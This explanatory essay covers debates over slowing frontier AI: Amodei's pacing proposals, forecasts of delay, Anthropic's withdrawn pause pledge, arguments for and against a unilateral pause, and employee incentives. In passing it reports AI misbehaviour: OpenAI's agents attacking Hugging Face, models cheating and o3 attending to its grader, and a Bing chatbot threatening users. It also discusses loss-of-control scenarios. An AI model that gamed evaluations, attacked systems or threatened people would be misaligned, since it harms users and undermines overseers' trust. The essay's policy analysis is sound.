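Postponing Anthropic's pretraining by six weeks has even less effect. Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can give up much of its lead while barely delaying dangerous AI. But Anthropic's stated purpose was security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be worth more than the delay itself.

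None of these measures comes close to a year. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait is generous, as it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. To get a year, governments would have to impose a much longer wait or add other limits. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Amodei's draft would allow something similar, since the agency could lengthen the wait, but he proposes no figure beyond 90 days.

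These numbers are far less certain than they look. Each is the median of a wide range, and the group's model had recently failed an important test. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

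The forecasters responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for AI fully automating AI research. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They could not determine why the model had been wrong, and said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

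One changed assumption can move the dates by more than any of Amodei's measures. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a similar model that separates two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which AI can learn from fast feedback. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a better model in practice, which is much harder to measure. If AI improves equally fast at both, it overtakes top experts at virtually everything in June 2027 in this model. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029.

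The estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. A 14-day wait adopted for every AI model slows development more than a single six-week delay to pretraining, and a 60-day wait slows it several times more than a 14-day one. Those comparisons probably hold even if the forecasting model's timing is badly wrong.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei still opposes a pause. In his November essay he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes "it is possible to build AI safely". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

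The argument about authoritarian states is the race objection, and it applies to slowing down as well as to stopping. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed too. He wants to lengthen the lead by tightening controls on chip exports, and believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That might justify slowing down for a few months, but a two-year slowdown would probably require the agreement with China that he considers so hard to get.

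Pacing may be no easier to verify than a pause, because inspectors would have to check how companies use their finished models. Embedded evaluators could do this at an American company, but China is unlikely to admit them to its companies. Pacing is more feasible than a pause mainly because it can begin in one country, or even one company, and because governments and investors object to it less.

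The benefits of AI also give little reason to prefer pacing to pausing if both cause the same delay. A company that spends a year making six months' progress loses as much time as one that stops for six months and then resumes at full speed, so patients would wait equally long for cures. A better argument for pacing is that researchers could study gradually stronger models, but a pause would keep the danger from increasing while they worked. Which matters more depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models, and Amodei himself thinks they can learn a great deal.

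Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and this is his main disagreement with those who want a halt. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they are willing to hold them back, so it is not fixed. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," he writes of the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that care is enough.

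Even if Amodei is right that people can build AI safely, a pause could still be desirable, because they may not yet know how. MIRI thinks they don't. Amodei and MIRI disagree about how long the remaining work will take, and whether developers can do it while still building stronger models. Amodei promises to stop if he changes his mind, which makes his position a kind of conditional pause. But he doesn't describe any evidence that would trigger it, and Anthropic would judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

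### Too weak

The AI Futures Project welcomed the November essay as a step in the right direction. It supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Lifland's main objection is that Amodei appears to think the United States could make the risk very small mostly by slowing down on its own, without an international agreement.

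The AI Futures Project also disagrees with the fifth element of Amodei's law, which would block a model until its safety has caught up with its capability. Someone would have to judge when that has happened, and the science of measuring these risks is poor. The group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because an inspector can measure that. It still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because that is better than trusting each company to weigh the risks of its own work.

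Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is far more critical. After the September essay, he compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50, and argued that the driver should stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the slower speed from 50 to 85. Supposing that there are six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, he calculates that 14-day waits would delay that loss of control by 84 days.

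Even that is more than the 37 days Gould and Bostock estimate, because Häggström assumes progress stops completely during each wait. But he is comparing the wait with everything Anthropic could do, including giving up the project, whereas Amodei describes it only as a first small step. The company can use the 14 days to learn how such a rule works before a government imposes a longer one. Häggström's stronger complaint is that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone while accepting only 14 for Anthropic. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

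Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such cases, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he believes that even the best practices anyone is likely to reach are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company in second place could raise standards too. Amodei agrees, but thinks it would have less influence.

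### Self-serving or exaggerated

Geo News reported that, after the June statement, people in the industry and White House officials also accused Anthropic of overstating the risks to hold back rivals in the name of safety. A shared limit on the pace of development would suit a leading company, because it would tend to keep companies in their current order. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing in September partly because companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

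Amodei's November proposals fit this charge less well. The federal law he proposes would bind the frontier companies, including Anthropic, and exempt smaller ones. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he says that obeying the federal law should not protect AI companies from being sued. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would normally ask for a federal law that blocked stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

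Anthropic listed its shares only 11 days before the essay, in an offering that raised $81 billion. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the essay came out. Investors evidently did not expect the measures to seriously damage the business. This could mean the measures are too mild to matter, as Häggström would say, or that investors expect customers and regulators to reward caution. One morning's trading can't show which, and it is very weak evidence of why Amodei wrote the essay.

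Some people think there is less to fear. Parekh counts Huang as the main dissenter among the chief executives, and some of the executives in the Reuters report thought recursive self-improvement was years away. If they are right, a slowdown now would give up progress for little benefit. However, a waiting period that applied only to significantly more capable models would also take effect less often if progress were slow.

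The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, made a broader argument against the June statement. It pointed out that three years after the 2023 letter, AI was in much wider use, humanity had survived and American unemployment was only 4.3 percent. The unemployment figure is reasonable evidence against predictions of mass job losses by then, but it has no bearing on whether companies could control a system more capable than any they had built. The project wrote this on 7 June, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

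## Whether one company should stop alone

The chief executives who backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 were all waiting for one another. Anthropic had promised to stop without waiting for the others, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. By autumn, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone were arguing about whether a leading company should stop alone.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

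In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could no longer keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic said it might loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe.

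Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company instead promised to publish a roadmap for its safety work and a report on risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also provides for outside reviews of those reports and recommends safety measures for the whole industry. The new policy keeps a narrower commitment to pause, but Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* points out that it depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic had always judged its own safeguards, but the old policy normally required it to stop if they weren't good enough.

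Anthropic's main reason was that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped and others didn't, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for (Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic repeated its warning about lone slowdowns in June, when it asked for the option of a worldwide pause (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

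Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so this argument was available when it made the promise. Since then, it had lost hope that other companies would promise the same or that governments would make them. But a promise to stop alone matters most when rivals are close, which is also when it is hardest to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. The change also makes it harder to rely on Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

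The Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic over the change on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

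The charge about the pause is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the new policy on its website and its chief science officer explained it to TIME. The statement also does not amount to a call for Anthropic to stop alone. Its signatories include Yampolskiy, Soares and the founder of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They agree on little beyond the view that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved.

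### Scott Alexander's case against SURA

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many people worried about AI read closely, had already addressed the question in a post called "Against SURA". SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect others to continue, that worried employees should quit, whatever their role, and that a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and sets out Alexander's argument before replying to it.

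Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause in AI development that everyone agrees to, including governments. But he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants a good fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Companies that take alignment seriously would race to widen their lead. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies caught up.

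Persuading companies to stop alone would undermine this plan, because the companies that worry most about alignment are the most likely to listen. If they stopped and a worldwide pause never came, the least worried companies would build superintelligence. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: alignment is almost hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help raise awareness and bring about a pause.

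Decker (2026) gives an economic version of the argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. A company can make its AI safer by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks risky, but both cost money and time, which it can afford only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, Decker argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right about that, a company that paused for a few months now would have time to rebuild its lead before the lead mattered most, but it would also have less reason to pause.

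### Stopping without surrendering

Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher who also signed the MisAnthropic Statement, thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of a lone pause to attack. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a better one. A frontier company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps stopped running smaller experiments aimed at improving capability. During the pause, its capability researchers work on alignment and products, so the company doesn't have to dismiss them. If the pause doesn't cause others to pause, the company resumes.

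The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It would invite other companies and governments to help make the definition stricter later. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety work, so reassigning staff this way is practical, at least on a small scale.

The effect of stopping alone depends heavily on what the company stops. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only days, because its other research continues. A company that also stopped its capability experiments would cause a much longer delay but give up more of its lead.

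Alexander would presumably prefer companies to promise that they will pause if others do. Irving argues that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, even though a company risks nothing until its rivals agree. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and companies rarely do that. Hassabis and Anthropic have both said they would support a pause if others joined, but no joint pause has followed. Someone has to stop first, and Irving proposes that one company do so.

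Under his plan, the company would still have to judge some ambiguous evidence to decide whether others had followed. If one rival postponed a training run but continued its experiments, the paused company's researchers and investors could easily disagree about whether that counted. Announcing in advance a review date and a list of what rivals had to do would help.

### Three policies compared

A leading company can continue, stop for good, or stop and resume if no one follows. The likely effects are:

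| | Continue | Stop for good | Stop, and resume if no one follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead | Available for a later pause | Gone within months | Shorter by about the length of the pause |
| Its influence | Lasts while its models are among the best | Large at first, then fades | Mostly kept, through its products |
| Rivals | Go on racing | Race without a leading competitor | Choose between a shared pause and a renewed race |
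| Time gained if no one follows | None now, perhaps some later | At most its lead | At most its lead or the length of the pause, whichever is shorter |

A company that stopped alone would directly delay AI progress only slightly, because the next company would catch up, probably within a few months, and progress would then continue much as before. The main strategic reason to stop alone is therefore the chance that others will follow.

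Rivals have more reason to follow a company that might resume than one that has stopped for good. A permanent stop leaves a rival with one fewer competitor, but if the stop is conditional, the rival knows that the leader will come back if it keeps racing. A rival that prefers a shared pause to a race should therefore join. If it prefers to race, it will use the pause to catch up, and the leader will lose some months before learning this.

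RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposed that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and about 60 percent if a rival does. He argued from those figures that stopping alone is a bad bet. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that a rival builds it first even if Anthropic continues, and that other companies stop if Anthropic does.

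Suppose instead that a company has a 50 percent chance of being first if it continues. The chance of a good outcome is then halfway between 80 and 60 percent, or 70 percent. Suppose also that a shared pause would raise it to 95 percent, and let p be the chance that stopping brings about a shared pause that would not have happened otherwise. Stopping for good is better than continuing if

0.95p + 0.6(1 − p) > 0.7

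which requires p to be above about 29 percent. If the company resumes when no one follows, and the lost months reduce its chance of being first from 50 to 40 percent, the 0.6 becomes 0.68. Now p has to be above only about 7 percent.

The table compares these figures with those of someone much more pessimistic about alignment. In both rows, stopping has the same effect on the company's chance of being first.

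| Chance of a good outcome if the company is first | If a rival is first | After a shared pause | p needed to stop for good | p needed to stop and perhaps resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 95% | 29% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 6% | 1% |

All these inputs are guesses, but they show why Alexander thinks despair about alignment makes SURA more reasonable. If the careful company would probably fail too, little is lost by letting a rival go first, so even a small chance of a shared pause is worth taking. Under the same guesses, Irving's version requires far less optimism about other companies and governments than SURA does. Someone could accept Alexander's whole case against stopping for good and still favour a pause of a few months.

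### What the answer depends on

The calculation above depends on the company losing only part of its lead during a short pause. If rivals could overtake it within weeks and it could never recover, a short pause would be almost as damaging as stopping for good.

A small lead is also a problem for Alexander's fallback, because the lead determines how long the careful companies could pause at the end. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is following roughly this plan and will probably have less than a month to spend on alignment when the time comes. Even a few months would be much less than the 1.3 years that Bostrom's model recommends for a final pause when the risk is 20 percent. The careful companies could pause for longer if they agreed to do it together, but Alexander accepts that they might not agree. A lead this short isn't worth much now or later, so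 a company has less to lose by risking it on a pause now.

Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices. He denies that this strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

There is some evidence that this works. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic pioneered. CA23, who thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But Anthropic's example has done more to spread safety procedures than to get anyone to stop. Its influence didn't produce the agreement on risks that it had hoped for,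 and Anthropic gave that as a reason for dropping its own promise to pause.

Nobody knows whether a stop would persuade governments to act, because no frontier company has tried a full one. The American government's response to Amodei's September plan was discouraging, but Anthropic gave up very little for that plan. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If its leaders risked much of that value by stopping, officials would find it harder to dismiss their warnings as marketing. China's leaders might be harder to persuade, since they could suspect an American company of stopping in public and continuing in secret.

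Even sympathetic observers can find a pause hard to check. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had really postponed anything in November, since it might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators would be a better safeguard, and Anthropic already has some. A company that wanted rivals to follow would need to let its evaluators confirm publicly that it had stopped.

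Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a worldwide pause may well fail and that many of the good outcomes would then come from the fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he disagrees that campaigning for companies to stop damages the fallback. He is unsure, but thinks extreme versions of SURA could damage it and reasonable ones probably help. A company that thinks the public and its own staff might turn against it has more reason to be careful, even if it never stops.

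### The moral argument

Even if stopping alone made a catastrophe slightly more likely, a company might still have a duty to stop. Mowshowitz's basic reply to Alexander is, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He thinks whoever continues bears a heavy burden of proof, though he doesn't claim that no reason could be good enough.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander used to answer his critics. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one should do so while its enemies keep theirs. Likewise, if a company tries its hardest to get a mutual pause and fails, he sees no reason for the better side to give up.

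Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one, and Pace asks whether an employee of the safety company should stay.

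The analogies differ mainly in whether the better side's weapon endangers everyone. Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to wipe out the world if Ukraine wins, but a company that wins the race to superintelligence could still kill everyone. Pace's doomsday device is therefore the closer comparison if alignment is likely to fail, while Alexander's comparisons are better if a careful company would almost certainly succeed at it. People who disagree about how much safer the careful company is will find different analogies convincing, so the analogies can't settle that disagreement.

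Buterin objects to Plan C because it isn't a rule that everyone could safely follow. He takes this test from Alexander's own earlier essays, which urged people to behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Those essays also distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing to build powerful AI is the second kind. Careless companies can race just as well as careful ones and be just as sure that they are the good side. If every company followed the rule "race if you would be more careful than your rivals", they would probably all race.

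Alexander replies that he favours bargaining and only wants companies to have a fallback if it fails. But companies that are already racing have less reason to bargain, because each may hope to win. Buterin's objection also matters in practice, since a company is a poor judge of whether it is more careful than its rivals. The objection applies much less to Irving's pause, because if every company were willing to stop first and resume only if others didn't join, they would all stop.

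A strict duty never to take part is harder to accept. Suppose an impartial observer knew that Anthropic would succeed 80 percent of the time and its rivals only 60 percent, and that no one would follow if it stopped. By stopping, Anthropic would avoid complicity but expose everyone else to greater danger, and most of those people would presumably prefer that it continue. In reality, no such observer exists, and Anthropic makes the estimate itself.

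Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is less certain than Mowshowitz about whether Anthropic should stop. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares says he is unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary.

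Soares thinks Anthropic fails this test. He writes that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei has since proposed a law that would let the government stop his own company from training a dangerous model, which is a real attempt to change the circumstances. But he still calls a pause undesirable, even though his main justification for racing is that others won't stop.

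## Whether careers explain the rejection of a halt

Anthropic's leaders decide whether Anthropic is careful enough to stay in the race, and they own a large part of the company. Some people who want a halt think such interests explain much of the opposition to one. According to this incentive objection, people in AI reject a halt because their pay, status or work depends on AI development continuing, and the same people with the same knowledge would think differently if they had less to lose. The objection doesn't imply that they are lying. It also can't show that a halt is a good idea, since people with a bad reason for an opinion may still be right.

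### Five mechanisms

Money is the simplest mechanism, since many AI employees own shares or options in their companies, and a halt would probably make these worth less. Status and interesting work could matter just as much to a researcher whose reputation comes from building better models. Safety groups outside the companies may depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models, donations and jobs. Optimists may also be more willing to take jobs in AI (self-selection), in which case the job didn't cause the opinion. Motivated reasoning makes convenient beliefs seem better supported than they are, usually without the person noticing.

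These mechanisms can operate together, but they predict different things:

| Mechanism | Who should oppose a halt most | What should change their position |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People with the most unsold shares | Selling the shares |
| Status and interesting work | Researchers who build new models, whatever they own | Equally good work during the halt |
| Dependence on goodwill | Groups that need the companies' money or access | Other funding, or a chance to speak anonymously |
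| Self-selection | People who were already optimistic when they joined | Nothing about the job |
| Motivated reasoning | People with a lot to lose, even in private | Leaving, perhaps slowly |

One former Google employee remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work there, then slowly becoming cynical again after leaving. Motivated reasoning would explain both changes, while self-selection would not, though spending time with colleagues who like advertising could have the same effect.

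### The money at stake

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of equity, or roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026). The average is misleading because early employees own so much of the total. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, had more than $10 million, so a typical holding is probably closer to $10 million.

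If a halt halved the share price, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose $22 million. That much money could influence almost anyone, but it doesn't necessarily give a selfish person a reason to oppose a halt. Someone who thought AI had a 10 percent chance of killing them within a decade might happily give up half of their $44 million to remove that risk. They would have much less reason to resign, because they would lose any unvested shares and the risk would hardly change.

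Money therefore better explains why worried employees stay in their jobs than why anyone would reject a worldwide halt. It could explain the rejection only if it affected what people believe, by making the danger seem smaller or a halt seem less feasible.

Giving money away doesn't remove the financial motive. Anthropic's seven founders hold about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to donate 80 percent, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The size of the donation also depends on the share price, so a founder who cares about the charities has another reason to want that price to be high. Some Anthropic employees have talked openly about the influence of equity. One said that owning it didn't affect their decisions much, and another said they cared far more about the company's effect on the world than about personal wealth. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own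 biases.

### What a pause would do to a company's staff

Incentives can also prevent a pause that a company's leaders want. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so many employees threatened to leave that he returned within days. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a sudden pause could provoke a similar revolt. It would most affect the people who train frontier models. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections within the company, so they could rally their colleagues. They could also take what they know to a rival that had not paused. A company that expected this would hesitate to pause, and if it paused anyway, the departures might speed up its competitors.

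The post recommends planning for a pause in advance. A company could warn employees when one became likely, perhaps using an internal prediction market, and have other projects ready for them. Anyone still unhappy could take paid leave, for several years if necessary. One reader suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a research project they would join if development stopped. Another wanted companies to pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value in a pause, instead of in shares, and a third wanted companies to buy back shares already issued.

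Some of this seems practical. As another reader pointed out, software companies often move people between very different teams, and those who keep the servers running needn't care much what the servers do. Buying back shares would be much harder now that the staff's holdings are worth $232 billion. A company could still pay new recruits in cash, but that wouldn't change things for the early employees, who have the most to lose.

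AI is also changing how much power employees have. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the company may soon lose less when researchers leave. It would then have less reason to fear an employee revolt against a pause, but employees who wanted a pause would also have less power to force one.

### Groups that depend on the companies

Much of the money for AI safety work outside the companies has come from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its supporters own Anthropic shares. Before Anthropic went public, one commentator guessed that people sympathetic to the movement owned $5 billion to $30 billion or more of its equity. Some people worry that groups hoping for some of this money will be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, or that advisers to wealthy donors won't recommend grants for campaigns to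 stop AI.

Some in the movement have felt uneasy about such money before. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls drafting a criticism that the incoming money seemed to be lowering standards. This was about six months before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. Rowe regretted not publishing the draft, and wrote about Anthropic in May 2026 partly for that reason.

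This is evidence of a temptation, but it doesn't show that anyone has given in to it. Some groups that need the companies' cooperation have published unflattering results. METR described how OpenAI's models cheat, and Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on the study that found extra training made o3 more attentive to its grader. But criticising a model is safer than calling for its maker to stop, so these groups may still not feel free to call for a halt.

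### Why safety researchers keep away from PauseAI

Many AI safety researchers don't support PauseAI, even though its campaign would give them more time. Careers don't completely explain this, because if they did, these researchers should also find the present course acceptable, and many don't. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński write that many people who join AI companies to reduce the danger consider the race unacceptably risky and would prefer a ban to the current path. They want these people to say so publicly.

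A person can want a ban but stay quiet because they doubt that campaigning for one is the best plan. Researchers with this doubt often think a ban is nearly impossible to get, and fear that a campaign that fell short would do harm. If campaigners shamed people into leaving AI companies, only those worried about the risks would go. One critic guessed that this might slow AI by 1 percent while making it less safe.

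In 2023 Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, raised a different worry, that campaigners would end up obstructing useful alignment research, as some environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. He described two ways the AI safety community might develop. It could become the place where the people who best understood AI models gathered to study them, with a culture like that of early computer hackers. When the public eventually demanded regulation, the community could supply experts to write and run it. Or it could become more like the environmental movement, with a wider reach but less appeal to the most capable researchers. He had already seen people hesitate to pay for ChatGPT in case they were contributing to the problem, and a friend of his had been called "worse than Hitler".

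One reader replied that the comparison could equally favour campaigning, since environmentalists have helped to pass laws and move enormous sums into clean technology, while technical research might not achieve enough in time. Ngo agreed that environmentalists had done well at funding renewable energy, but thought money would do less for alignment research, where progress is harder to measure. He added that he would also like AI development to go more slowly, and that he wasn't asking campaigners to stop.

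Ngo had an obvious conflict of interest, which he disclosed more prominently after a reader asked him to, but his argument should still be judged on what has happened since. By July 2026 more than 1,000 AI company employees had signed a letter about pacing frontier AI development, and a few engineers have endorsed a permanent ban. Campaigning seems to have driven away fewer technical people than he feared, though nobody can know how many more might have joined a community with a different culture.

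### Whether safety researchers should quit

The attack on Hugging Face revived an argument about whether safety researchers should work at AI companies. Under SURA, every worried employee would leave. Some critics object more narrowly to safety work itself. They think much of it hides a model's faults without fixing them, which makes the product easier to sell and deprives the public of warnings. One critic argued that if researchers had refused to clean up the Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023, its faults would have held back commercial progress.

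Others think the companies would have hired less responsible people instead. Some point to Elon Musk's xAI, which has few alignment researchers and whose chatbot once called itself "MechaHitler". That suggests safety staff affect how models behave in public, but it doesn't show whether the effect is good. The staff should stay if they are making models safe, but if they are only making them presentable, the critics would rather see every company embarrassed as xAI was.

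The head of a programme that trains safety researchers, many of whom go on to work at the companies, gave several reasons for staying: the next serious incident might kill people, careless companies will produce warnings anyway, and researchers will be needed during a pause, when they will need well-behaved models to help them. The programme head admitted an obvious incentive to reach this conclusion, because otherwise much of the programme's work might have been counterproductive. A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who also admitted bias, distrusted any plan to make things worse now so that they would be better later, because people who try this usually only make things worse.

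The answer probably depends on the work. Keeping secure records of what agents do, or giving outsiders the access they need to assess a model, makes problems easier to see. Training a model until it stops showing a fault in tests may make them harder to see. Researchers can also leave a lab without leaving the field. One Anthropic researcher has moved to METR, where people can study frontier models without owning a share of them. But jobs outside the labs are limited, and one researcher estimated that the most promising experiments cost tens of millions of dollars each, which few outside groups can afford.

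People on both sides of the argument over whether to quit AI companies mostly agree that AI could kill everyone, so wanting AI to go ahead can't explain why they disagree. Staying is still the more comfortable conclusion for someone who already has the job. The argument for quitting early is that resignations threaten a company only while it needs the people who resign.

### Insiders who say it could kill everyone

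Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its staff must stay for six before any equity vests, so he left with none, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still has shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company as well, so he was also speaking against his remaining financial interest. Earlier resignations are weaker evidence, because those researchers had presumably stayed long enough to keep their shares, and not all of the resignations were clearly about a halt. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, he warned of a "whole series of interconnected crises", of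 which AI was only one, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

Coxon's claims were more limited than many headlines suggested. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

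Two senior colleagues who kept their jobs supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing models, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Senior employees usually own more equity, so if money influenced them mainly by making the danger seem small, they should be less concerned than junior employees. But they also know more, which could outweigh the effect of the money.

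Critics say that such warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and valuable. If so, employees should sound more alarmed in public than in private. But Coxon said that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and are more frightened among themselves. He is only one witness, but he no longer had a financial interest in Anthropic's share price.

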